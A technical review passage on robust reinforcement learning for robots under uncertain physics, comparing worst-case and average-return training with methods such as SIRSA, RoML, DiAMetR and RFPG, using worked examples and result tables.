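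The scores should include the average return, the worst-10% return and a thorough search for the true minimum. In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe and colleagues searched for the worst disturbing forces by training three new adversaries against each finished policy for 2 million steps. They recorded the policy's return every 100,000 steps and took the lowest of the 60 results. A similar search over density and friction could find failures that 100 random environments miss. Retesting the policy on new episodes in the worst environment found would then remove the bias from picking the unluckiest result.

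Four seeds per version are too few for a reliable comparison. The recurrent policy's worst-10% return on HalfCheetah had a standard deviation of 355. If every version varied that much, four seeds each would reliably detect only differences of about 700 points or more. Detecting a difference of 300 would take about 22 seeds each.

The amount of computation would be manageable. With 22 seeds, five RRLS tasks and 5 million steps per run, the two recurrent versions would take about 7,700 hours in total to train at the speed Ni and colleagues reported. Ni and colleagues could fit eight runs at once on one graphics card, so a single card might finish in about 40 days, not counting tuning or any extra steps needed for the curves to flatten.

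## When experience does not reveal the parameter in time, and methods that combine both approaches

A comparison of policies with and without memory should also include tasks in which memory cannot help. Xie and colleagues built such a task, in which a robot arm must insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box has a small hole that fits only thin pegs, while the farther box fits every peg but takes longer to reach. The policy's input doesn't include the peg's width or how far a command will move the arm's joints, and the episode is long enough to try only one box.

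The arm's first few moves show how strongly it responds to commands. But nothing that happens on the way to the boxes depends on the peg's width, so the arm finds out whether the peg fits only when it is too late to use the other box.

Suppose the near box earns 40 points if the peg fits and nothing if it doesn't, while the far box always earns 25. A policy that maximises average return picks the near box whenever the probability of a fit is above 62.5 per cent, but one that maximises worst-case return picks the far box unless a fit is certain. Memory doesn't change either choice, so the engineer still has to choose between the average and the worst case.

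### Two environments with the same history

Xie and colleagues define the problem formally. Let P(h|p, π) be the probability that policy π produces the history h in environment p. The parameter p is non-identifiable under π at step t if there is another value p′ for which

P(h|p, π) = P(h|p′, π) for every history h up to step t.

Bayes' rule then leaves the odds between p and p′ where they started.

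Whether a parameter is identifiable depends on the policy as well as the robot. In the ten-step example with actions L, R and C, playing L once reveals the environment, but a policy that always plays C never reveals it. The peg's width becomes identifiable only after the arm has tried a box, which is too late to help choose that box.

Confusing two environments matters only if they require different behaviour. Xie and colleagues measure the harm as the return a policy loses when the parameter is p but the policy acts as though the parameter were p′. With the invented rewards above, taking a wide peg to the near box loses 25 points, and taking a thin peg to the far box loses 15.

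### A parameter outside the training range

A policy can also fail because its training never included the true parameter value. Under Bayes' rule, a value that starts with probability 0 stays at 0, whatever the evidence. Suppose the Hopper trained on frictions from 0.5 to 1.1 and the real friction is 0.2. Its belief can only settle on the value in that range that best predicts what it observes, probably 0.5, and it becomes more certain of this wrong value with every step.

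A recurrent network doesn't apply Bayes' rule exactly, so its behaviour outside the training range is hard to predict. Recurrent policies had lower extrapolation scores on SunBlaze. Ajay, Gupta and colleagues illustrate the same problem in *Distributionally Adaptive Meta Reinforcement Learning* with a robot that searches for a hidden goal. The robot searches the training area efficiently, but if the goal lies slightly outside that area, it explores badly and fails to adapt.

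### A parameter that changes during the episode

Inference corrects itself more slowly as evidence accumulates. In the earlier Hopper example, after 20 gentle pushes on the rough floor and the expected six slides, the odds that the floor is slippery are about one in a billion. If the robot then steps onto a slippery patch, it would need about 24 more gentle pushes before its belief stopped favouring a hard push, but it will push hard and fall long before then.

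One remedy is to assume that the floor may change at any step. If the belief allows a 1 per cent chance of a change per step, three slides in a row are enough to make the robot cautious. But this doesn't prevent the first mistake. When the probability of a slippery floor is only about 1 per cent, a hard push has the higher expected reward, so a policy trained on average return will push hard, whereas a policy trained for the worst case would keep pushing gently.

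### SIRSA: an uncertainty set that shrinks

At the start of an episode, SIRSA, the method of Xie and colleagues, receives an uncertainty set, given by a centre and a half-width for each parameter. It then repeats three steps:

1. Several networks each predict the parameters from the current set and the latest experience.
2. The mean of their predictions becomes the new centre, and their standard deviation becomes the new half-width.
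3. The policy receives the state and the new set, and chooses an action.

The following made-up example of an update uses five networks, whereas Xie and colleagues used four. The initial set allows the response to commands to range from 0.5 to 1.5 times normal, and the peg's width from 12 to 22 mm.

| | Five predictions | New centre | New half-width | New set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to commands | 1.18, 1.19, 1.20, 1.21, 1.22 | 1.20 | 0.014 | 1.19 to 1.21 |
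| Peg width (mm) | 15, 16, 18, 20, 21 | 18 | 2.3 | 15.7 to 20.3 |

The arm's response is now known almost exactly, but the peg's width is still uncertain. If the near box takes pegs up to 19 mm, 72 per cent of the widths in the new set fit. The near box is therefore worth 28.7 points on average, and a policy trained to maximise the average would choose it over the far box's 25. Over the worst half of the set, the near box is worth only 17.4, so a policy trained to maximise CVaR with α = 0.5 would choose the far box.

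To train such a policy, SIRSA draws 50 parameter values from the current set and uses a critic, which takes the parameter as an input, to estimate the return for each. It adjusts the policy to raise the CVaR of these estimates. Like EPOpt, it starts with ordinary training, and on HalfCheetah it switches to CVaR for the last 0.5 million of 3 million steps.

The half-width is an unreliable measure of uncertainty, however. Each network trains to minimise squared error, so its ideal prediction is the mean of the parameter given the evidence. If every width from 12 to 22 mm is equally likely and the evidence reveals nothing, five perfectly trained networks would all predict 17 mm, the half-width would be 0, and SIRSA would treat an unknown width as known. The half-width reflects uncertainty only when imperfect training makes the networks' predictions differ. Networks that predicted a spread as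 well as a mean, as variBAD's encoder does, would avoid this problem.

SIRSA also does little to encourage exploration. Its critic receives the state, the action and the parameter but not the uncertainty set, so its value estimates cannot reflect the benefit of an action that makes the set smaller. Xie and colleagues tested only parameters that the robot could identify in a single step or not at all. They leave to future work parameters that take a deliberate sequence of actions to identify.

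### Which half of SIRSA helped

Xie and colleagues tested each policy on 20 new uncertainty sets. They drew 50 environments from each set and took the lowest return as the worst case. The table shows means and standard errors over ten seeds. "Inference only" is SIRSA without the CVaR objective. "EPOpt with sets" has no inference, but its policy receives the initial set.

| Worst-case return | Inference only | EPOpt with sets | SIRSA | SIRSA's best α | Oracle |
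|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around an obstacle | 37.6 ± 0.3 | 37.1 ± 0.5 | 37.9 ± 0.2 | 0.25 or 0.5 | 38.6 ± 0.3 |
| Minitaur (four-legged robot) | 174 ± 11 | 183 ± 8 | 188 ± 8 | 1 | 172 ± 4 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,774 ± 318 | 3,806 ± 224 | 4,146 ± 112 | 1 | 4,246 ± 59 |
| Peg insertion | 73.7 ± 4.3 | 70.6 ± 3.6 | 83.4 ± 4.5 | 0.5 | 78.2 ± 3.6 |

SIRSA has the highest worst-case return of the three methods on every task. Its lead is clearest on peg insertion, where it scores 18 per cent higher than EPOpt with sets and 13 per cent higher than inference alone. Only the relative scores are informative for this task, because some returns exceed 50 even though the task is described as giving at most one point in each of 50 steps. Plain EPOpt, which trains for the whole range and receives no initial set, scores 43.2.

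For each method with an α, Xie and colleagues tried four values and reported the best. On the Minitaur and the HalfCheetah, SIRSA did best with α = 1, which is the plain average over the inferred set. Lower values gave worse results, and on the Minitaur α = 0.5 reduced the worst-case return from 188 to 167. Adding worst-case optimisation to inference therefore did not help on these two robots. It may have helped on peg insertion, where SIRSA scored 83.4 with α = 0.5 and 73.5 with α = 1, but this difference is only about 1.5 standard errors. Choosing α by the test scores also favours SIRSA over inference alone, which has no α.

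EPOpt with sets likewise did best with α = 1 on every task except peg insertion. Most of the comparisons in the table are therefore between methods trained on an average, and SIRSA's advantage over EPOpt with sets on the Minitaur and the HalfCheetah can't come from a more cautious objective.

Two simpler tests each left only one parameter unknown. When that was the obstacle's size, EPOpt with sets had a better worst case than inference, because the robot could learn the size only by hitting the obstacle. Inference did better when the robot's speed was unknown, because one step revealed it.

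SIRSA also performed well when the initial set did not contain the true parameters. As the true parameters moved further outside that set, SIRSA's return fell more slowly than that of the methods without inference. The same was true of SIRSA without CVaR, which uses inference alone, so the protection must come from inference. A wrong initial set is a milder problem than a parameter outside the training range, because the networks may have been trained on the true value as part of another set.

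In another HalfCheetah test, the parameters changed every 50 steps of a 500-step episode. SIRSA averaged 4,913, about the same as its 4,872 with fixed parameters. Inference alone averaged 4,277, and EPOpt with sets averaged 4,336. In the experiments, SIRSA's networks took one transition at a time as input, so earlier transitions affected the new set only through the previous set, which helps when the parameters change. The oracle was given the new parameters but scored only 4,580, so it was not a true upper bound.

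### RoML: training a policy with memory on its worst environments

SIRSA needs the true parameters to train its networks and its critic. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) instead takes an existing method for training history-dependent policies, such as variBAD or PEARL, and changes which environments it trains on. Its objective is CVaR over environments.

Their simpler algorithm, CVaR-ML, resembles EPOpt but keeps the worst environments of each batch instead of the worst episodes. Algorithms such as PPO make an episode's actions more likely if its return exceeds a baseline, usually the critic's prediction. Suppose EPOpt keeps the worst tenth of episodes, which all return 300 or less, and the baseline is 200. The update then reinforces the actions of an episode that returns 300, although they failed. The only baseline that avoids this bias is 300, the top of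 the tail, but no episode in the tail exceeds it, so the policy has no successful episode to learn from. CVaR-ML also keeps the good episodes from difficult environments, and the policy can learn from those.

Greenberg and colleagues prove that selecting the worst environments, rather than the worst episodes, gives an unbiased gradient with any fixed baseline, because a policy affects how often it has a bad episode but not how often the simulator draws a slippery floor. The proof doesn't rely on memory, so the result should also hold for memoryless policies. The bias from selecting episodes may be one reason why EPOpt is hard to train. However, the proof assumes that the algorithm knows which environments are the worst, and in their experiments Greenberg and colleagues ranked each environment by a single run, so luck still affected the selection.

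CVaR-ML also discards most of its data. RoML, the main method, avoids this by drawing difficult environments more often:

1. Draw a batch of environments from the current training distribution, run the policy in each, and update the policy on all of them.
2. Take the worst fifth of the batch and fit a new distribution to it, with weights that correct for how often the current distribution draws each environment.
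3. Draw the next batch from the new distribution.

If the robot does badly on slippery floors, each round shifts the training distribution towards lower friction. RoML estimates the α-quantile of returns under the original distribution and uses it to stop the training distribution from narrowing beyond the worst fraction α of environments. With α = 0.05, nearly all the data can come from the worst 5% of environments, which makes RoML up to 20 times as data-efficient as CVaR-ML.

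RoML requires control over the training environments, knowledge of their original distribution and a family of distributions to choose from. If each distribution in the family can have only one peak, RoML can't concentrate training on very slippery and very rough floors at once.

In one test, the agent can learn the parameter only by taking a risk. It has to reach a target by either a short path across a bridge or a longer, safer path. Rain affects the agent only on the bridge, where it makes the agent's movements unpredictable and can cause it to fall off. VariBAD learned to take the bridge and occasionally fell. RoML and CVaR-ML took the longer path, which improved the mean return over the worst 1 per cent of weather conditions. RoML's average return was still competitive with variBAD's.

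On simulated robots, RoML raised the worst-5% return in all 18 experiments, 12 with variBAD and six with PEARL. The table shows the HalfCheetah tasks with hidden physics, each tested in 1,000 environments with 30 seeds. CeSoR is an earlier CVaR method for ordinary reinforcement learning, built on PPO.

| Hidden parameters | CeSoR | CVaR-ML | VariBAD | RoML with variBAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body mass | 902 | 38 | 1,072 | 1,259 |
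| Mass, head size and damping | 478 | 76 | 835 | 935 |
| Ten parameters, first choice | 637 | 120 | 1,126 | 1,227 |
| Ten parameters, second choice | 981 | 141 | 1,536 | 1,697 |
| Ten parameters, third choice | 664 | 81 | 988 | 999 |

Since RoML and variBAD differ only in the environments they train on, comparing them isolates the effect of worst-case training on policies with memory. RoML's gains over variBAD range from 1 to 17 per cent. On a simulated humanoid they were 6 to 7 per cent when the physics varied, and on the four-legged Ant about 1 per cent or less. RoML used variBAD's settings without further tuning and took no noticeable extra time.

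The gain in bad environments usually came without a gain in average return, which rose in only five of the 18 experiments. Results also depend heavily on the training procedure. CVaR-ML, which has the same objective as RoML but updates the policy on a twentieth of each batch, failed on every HalfCheetah task. VariBAD, trained on average return, had a better worst-5% return than CeSoR on all five tasks, although the two methods differ in more than their objective and memory.

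### A wrong belief about a group of environments

SIRSA and RoML guard against bad environments, but a policy that acts on a belief can also fail in an easy environment if the belief is wrong. *Group Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Latent Variables* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) trains a policy to do well under the worst belief near the one it has inferred.

One method that combines both approaches first divides the environments into groups. In one task, a spacecraft has to land with engines that may be wired normally or the wrong way round, and that may have high or low power. The wiring matters more, so it defines the groups. The policy receives the state and a belief b, which assigns a probability to each group. During training, an adversary may shift a limited share ξ of the probability from one group to another, and the policy maximises its expected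 return under the worst resulting belief.

In an invented example, the belief assigns probability 0.9 to normal wiring and 0.1 to reversed wiring. A fast landing is worth 100 with normal wiring and −200 with reversed wiring, so its expected value is 70. With ξ = 0.2, the adversary lowers the probability of normal wiring to 0.7, and the expected value falls to 10. A slow landing, worth 30 in both cases, would then be the better choice.

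The groups limit what the adversary can do. Suppose that the two normal environments are worth 120 and 80, and the two reversed ones −150 and −250, with equal probability within each group. An adversary that could act on single environments would move 0.2 of probability from the best environment to the worst, lowering the value from 70 to −4. Xu and colleagues prove that the value under an adversary restricted to groups is always at least as high. This is because the restricted adversary is weaker, so the result doesn't by itself show that the policy will do better on a real robot.

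The restriction made training more stable. Without groups, adversarial training became unstable on HalfCheetah even with ξ = 0.05, while the grouped version remained stable up to 0.2 and became unstable from 0.25 upwards.

In a simulated football task, the groups correspond to how the other players behave. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2023) give the success rates under noisy evidence about the group on the project's website, measured over 20 episodes in each of four environments.

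| | Mild noise: all | Mild noise: worst environment | Strong noise: all | Strong noise: worst environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary acting on groups | 94% | 85% | 88% | 65% |
| Adversary acting on single environments | 79% | 55% | 66% | 35% |
| Trained with the true group | 70% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The policy that always received the true group in training had not learned to allow for errors in that input, so it did badly when the input was wrong. On the landing task, however, the grouped method outscored it only when the noise was high. The same risk applies to any explicit inference method that trains the policy on true parameters and gives it estimates at deployment. The noise here was artificial, and real estimators may fail in other ways.

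### Evidence that another policy collected

An estimator can also become unreliable when the robot starts to behave differently. The probability of a history is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. If the policy doesn't receive the parameter p as an input, its action probabilities are the same for every p and cancel in Bayes' rule, so only the transitions provide evidence about p.

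A network that learns to infer p from a fixed dataset may use the actions anyway. Such datasets are often collected with a different policy in each environment. If the policy on slippery floors took short steps, the network may learn that short steps mean a slippery floor. It would then wrongly infer a slippery floor when a cautious robot took short steps on a rough one.

*Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (2022) measures this effect by using unfamiliar policies to collect the evidence. Returns fell for nearly all the methods tested. On a HalfCheetah task with a hidden target speed, an offline version of PEARL almost failed to identify the task. An estimator trained on the true task labels maintained its performance on the same task, which supports using the simulator's true parameters when they are available.

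*Behavior-agnostic Task Inference for Robust Offline In-context Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Zhong and Wang, 2025) removes the learned encoder. Its method, BATI, learns a model of how the environments respond to actions, then searches for the task description that makes the observed transitions most likely. This search doesn't depend on why the actions were chosen. In tests on simulated robots, BATI outperformed the other methods when the evidence came from unfamiliar behaviour, even in very noisy environments. It doesn't help with the peg, because the observed transitions are equally likely for every width.

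*Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists unfamiliar evidence as a cause of unreliable inference, and adds that rare rewards and environments outside the training distribution make the problem worse.

### Inferring how far the world has shifted

When the real environments may lie outside the training range, an engineer has to decide how large a shift to prepare for. DiAMetR, by Ajay and colleagues, trains several recurrent policies, each for a different size of shift, and picks one after deployment.

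The first policy trains on the original distribution of environments. Each of the others trains against an adversary that may change this distribution up to a KL divergence of ε, with ε increasing from one policy to the next. DiAMetR also learns a model that turns a short vector into rewards or dynamics, so the adversary can choose unusual vectors to create environments that the simulator never provided.

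The policies minimise worst-case regret, which here encourages wider exploration instead of caution. When searching for a hidden goal, a policy prepared for a larger shift also looks outside the original area, which takes longer if the goal is in the usual place. In a simplified version of the problem, Ajay and colleagues show that the extra regret grows roughly with the square root of the ratio between the ε used in training and the true shift, dividing the larger by the smaller. Preparing for a shift four times too large therefore adds about as much regret as preparing for one four times too small.

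After deployment, DiAMetR chooses among the policies by Thompson sampling, which tries a policy more often when it is more likely to be the best. In four simulated tasks, it matched or outperformed RL², variBAD and a third method, and its lead grew with the size of the shift. Only one task, steering through unknown wind, varied the dynamics, while the other three varied the rewards.

The selection took 250 rounds of several episodes each. Ajay and colleagues gave the competing methods the same number of rounds for further training, so the comparison is fair, but few owners of a physical robot could run that many trials. DiAMetR suits a fleet of robots that all face the same shift and can survive early failures, but it cannot help a robot that a single failure would destroy.

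### Worst-case training with memory when the models are known

If the engineer has an exact model of every possible environment, a computer can find a policy's worst environment without sampling. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) studies problems with a finite set of such models. An adversary picks one at the start and keeps it for the whole episode. The agent observes only part of the state, and its policy has a small memory with a fixed number of settings. After each observation, the policy determines the action and the new memory setting.

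The RFPG algorithm alternates between two steps. A verification tool finds the model in which the current policy performs worst, and ten small gradient steps then improve the policy in that model. The tool merges transitions that are identical in many models, so it doesn't have to check every model separately. In one example, an agent must get past an obstacle in one of three positions while wind pushes it off course. Two memory settings were enough for the agent to work out where the obstacle was, and the policy hit it with a probability of at most about 2 per cent.

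In the experiments, gradient ascent trained a policy with the same kind of memory to maximise its average value over ten models. The table compares this policy's worst-case value with that of RFPG trained on the same ten models. The first two result columns cover the ten training models, and the last two cover the full set. A score below 1 is worse than the reference, which for the full set is RFPG trained on all the models.

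| Problem | Models in full set | Ten models: average training | Ten models: RFPG | Full set: average training on ten | Full set: RFPG on ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, smaller | 81 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 0.96 | 1 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 0.98 | 1 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles, larger | about 12,000 | 0.68 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
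| DPM | about 131,000 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

When both used the same ten models, worst-case training always did at least as well as average training, and on those models it did much better in the last three problems. Memory alone was therefore not enough for these policies to achieve the best worst-case performance. Some of the largest gaps may reflect slow computation, because Galesloot and colleagues gave each method one hour and scored any that ran out of time as a random policy.

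Training on more models was not always better. On Avoid, RFPG trained on ten models scored 23 per cent higher over the full set than RFPG trained on all 1,600, and even average training on ten scored 10 per cent higher. RFPG is not guaranteed to find the best policy, and a large set leaves it less time to improve the policy. Picking models at random, as domain randomisation does, worked nearly as well on Network as searching for the worst one, but gave much worse and less stable results on DPM.

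The largest of these problems has about 13,000 states, and RFPG needs the exact transition probabilities in every model. A walking robot has continuous states, and its simulator is only approximately right. SIRSA and RoML can train in such a simulator, but Schnitzer and colleagues point out that no existing algorithm for robust meta-reinforcement learning guarantees a policy's performance in new environments. Their own certificate can cover policies with memory, though these take more computation to evaluate.
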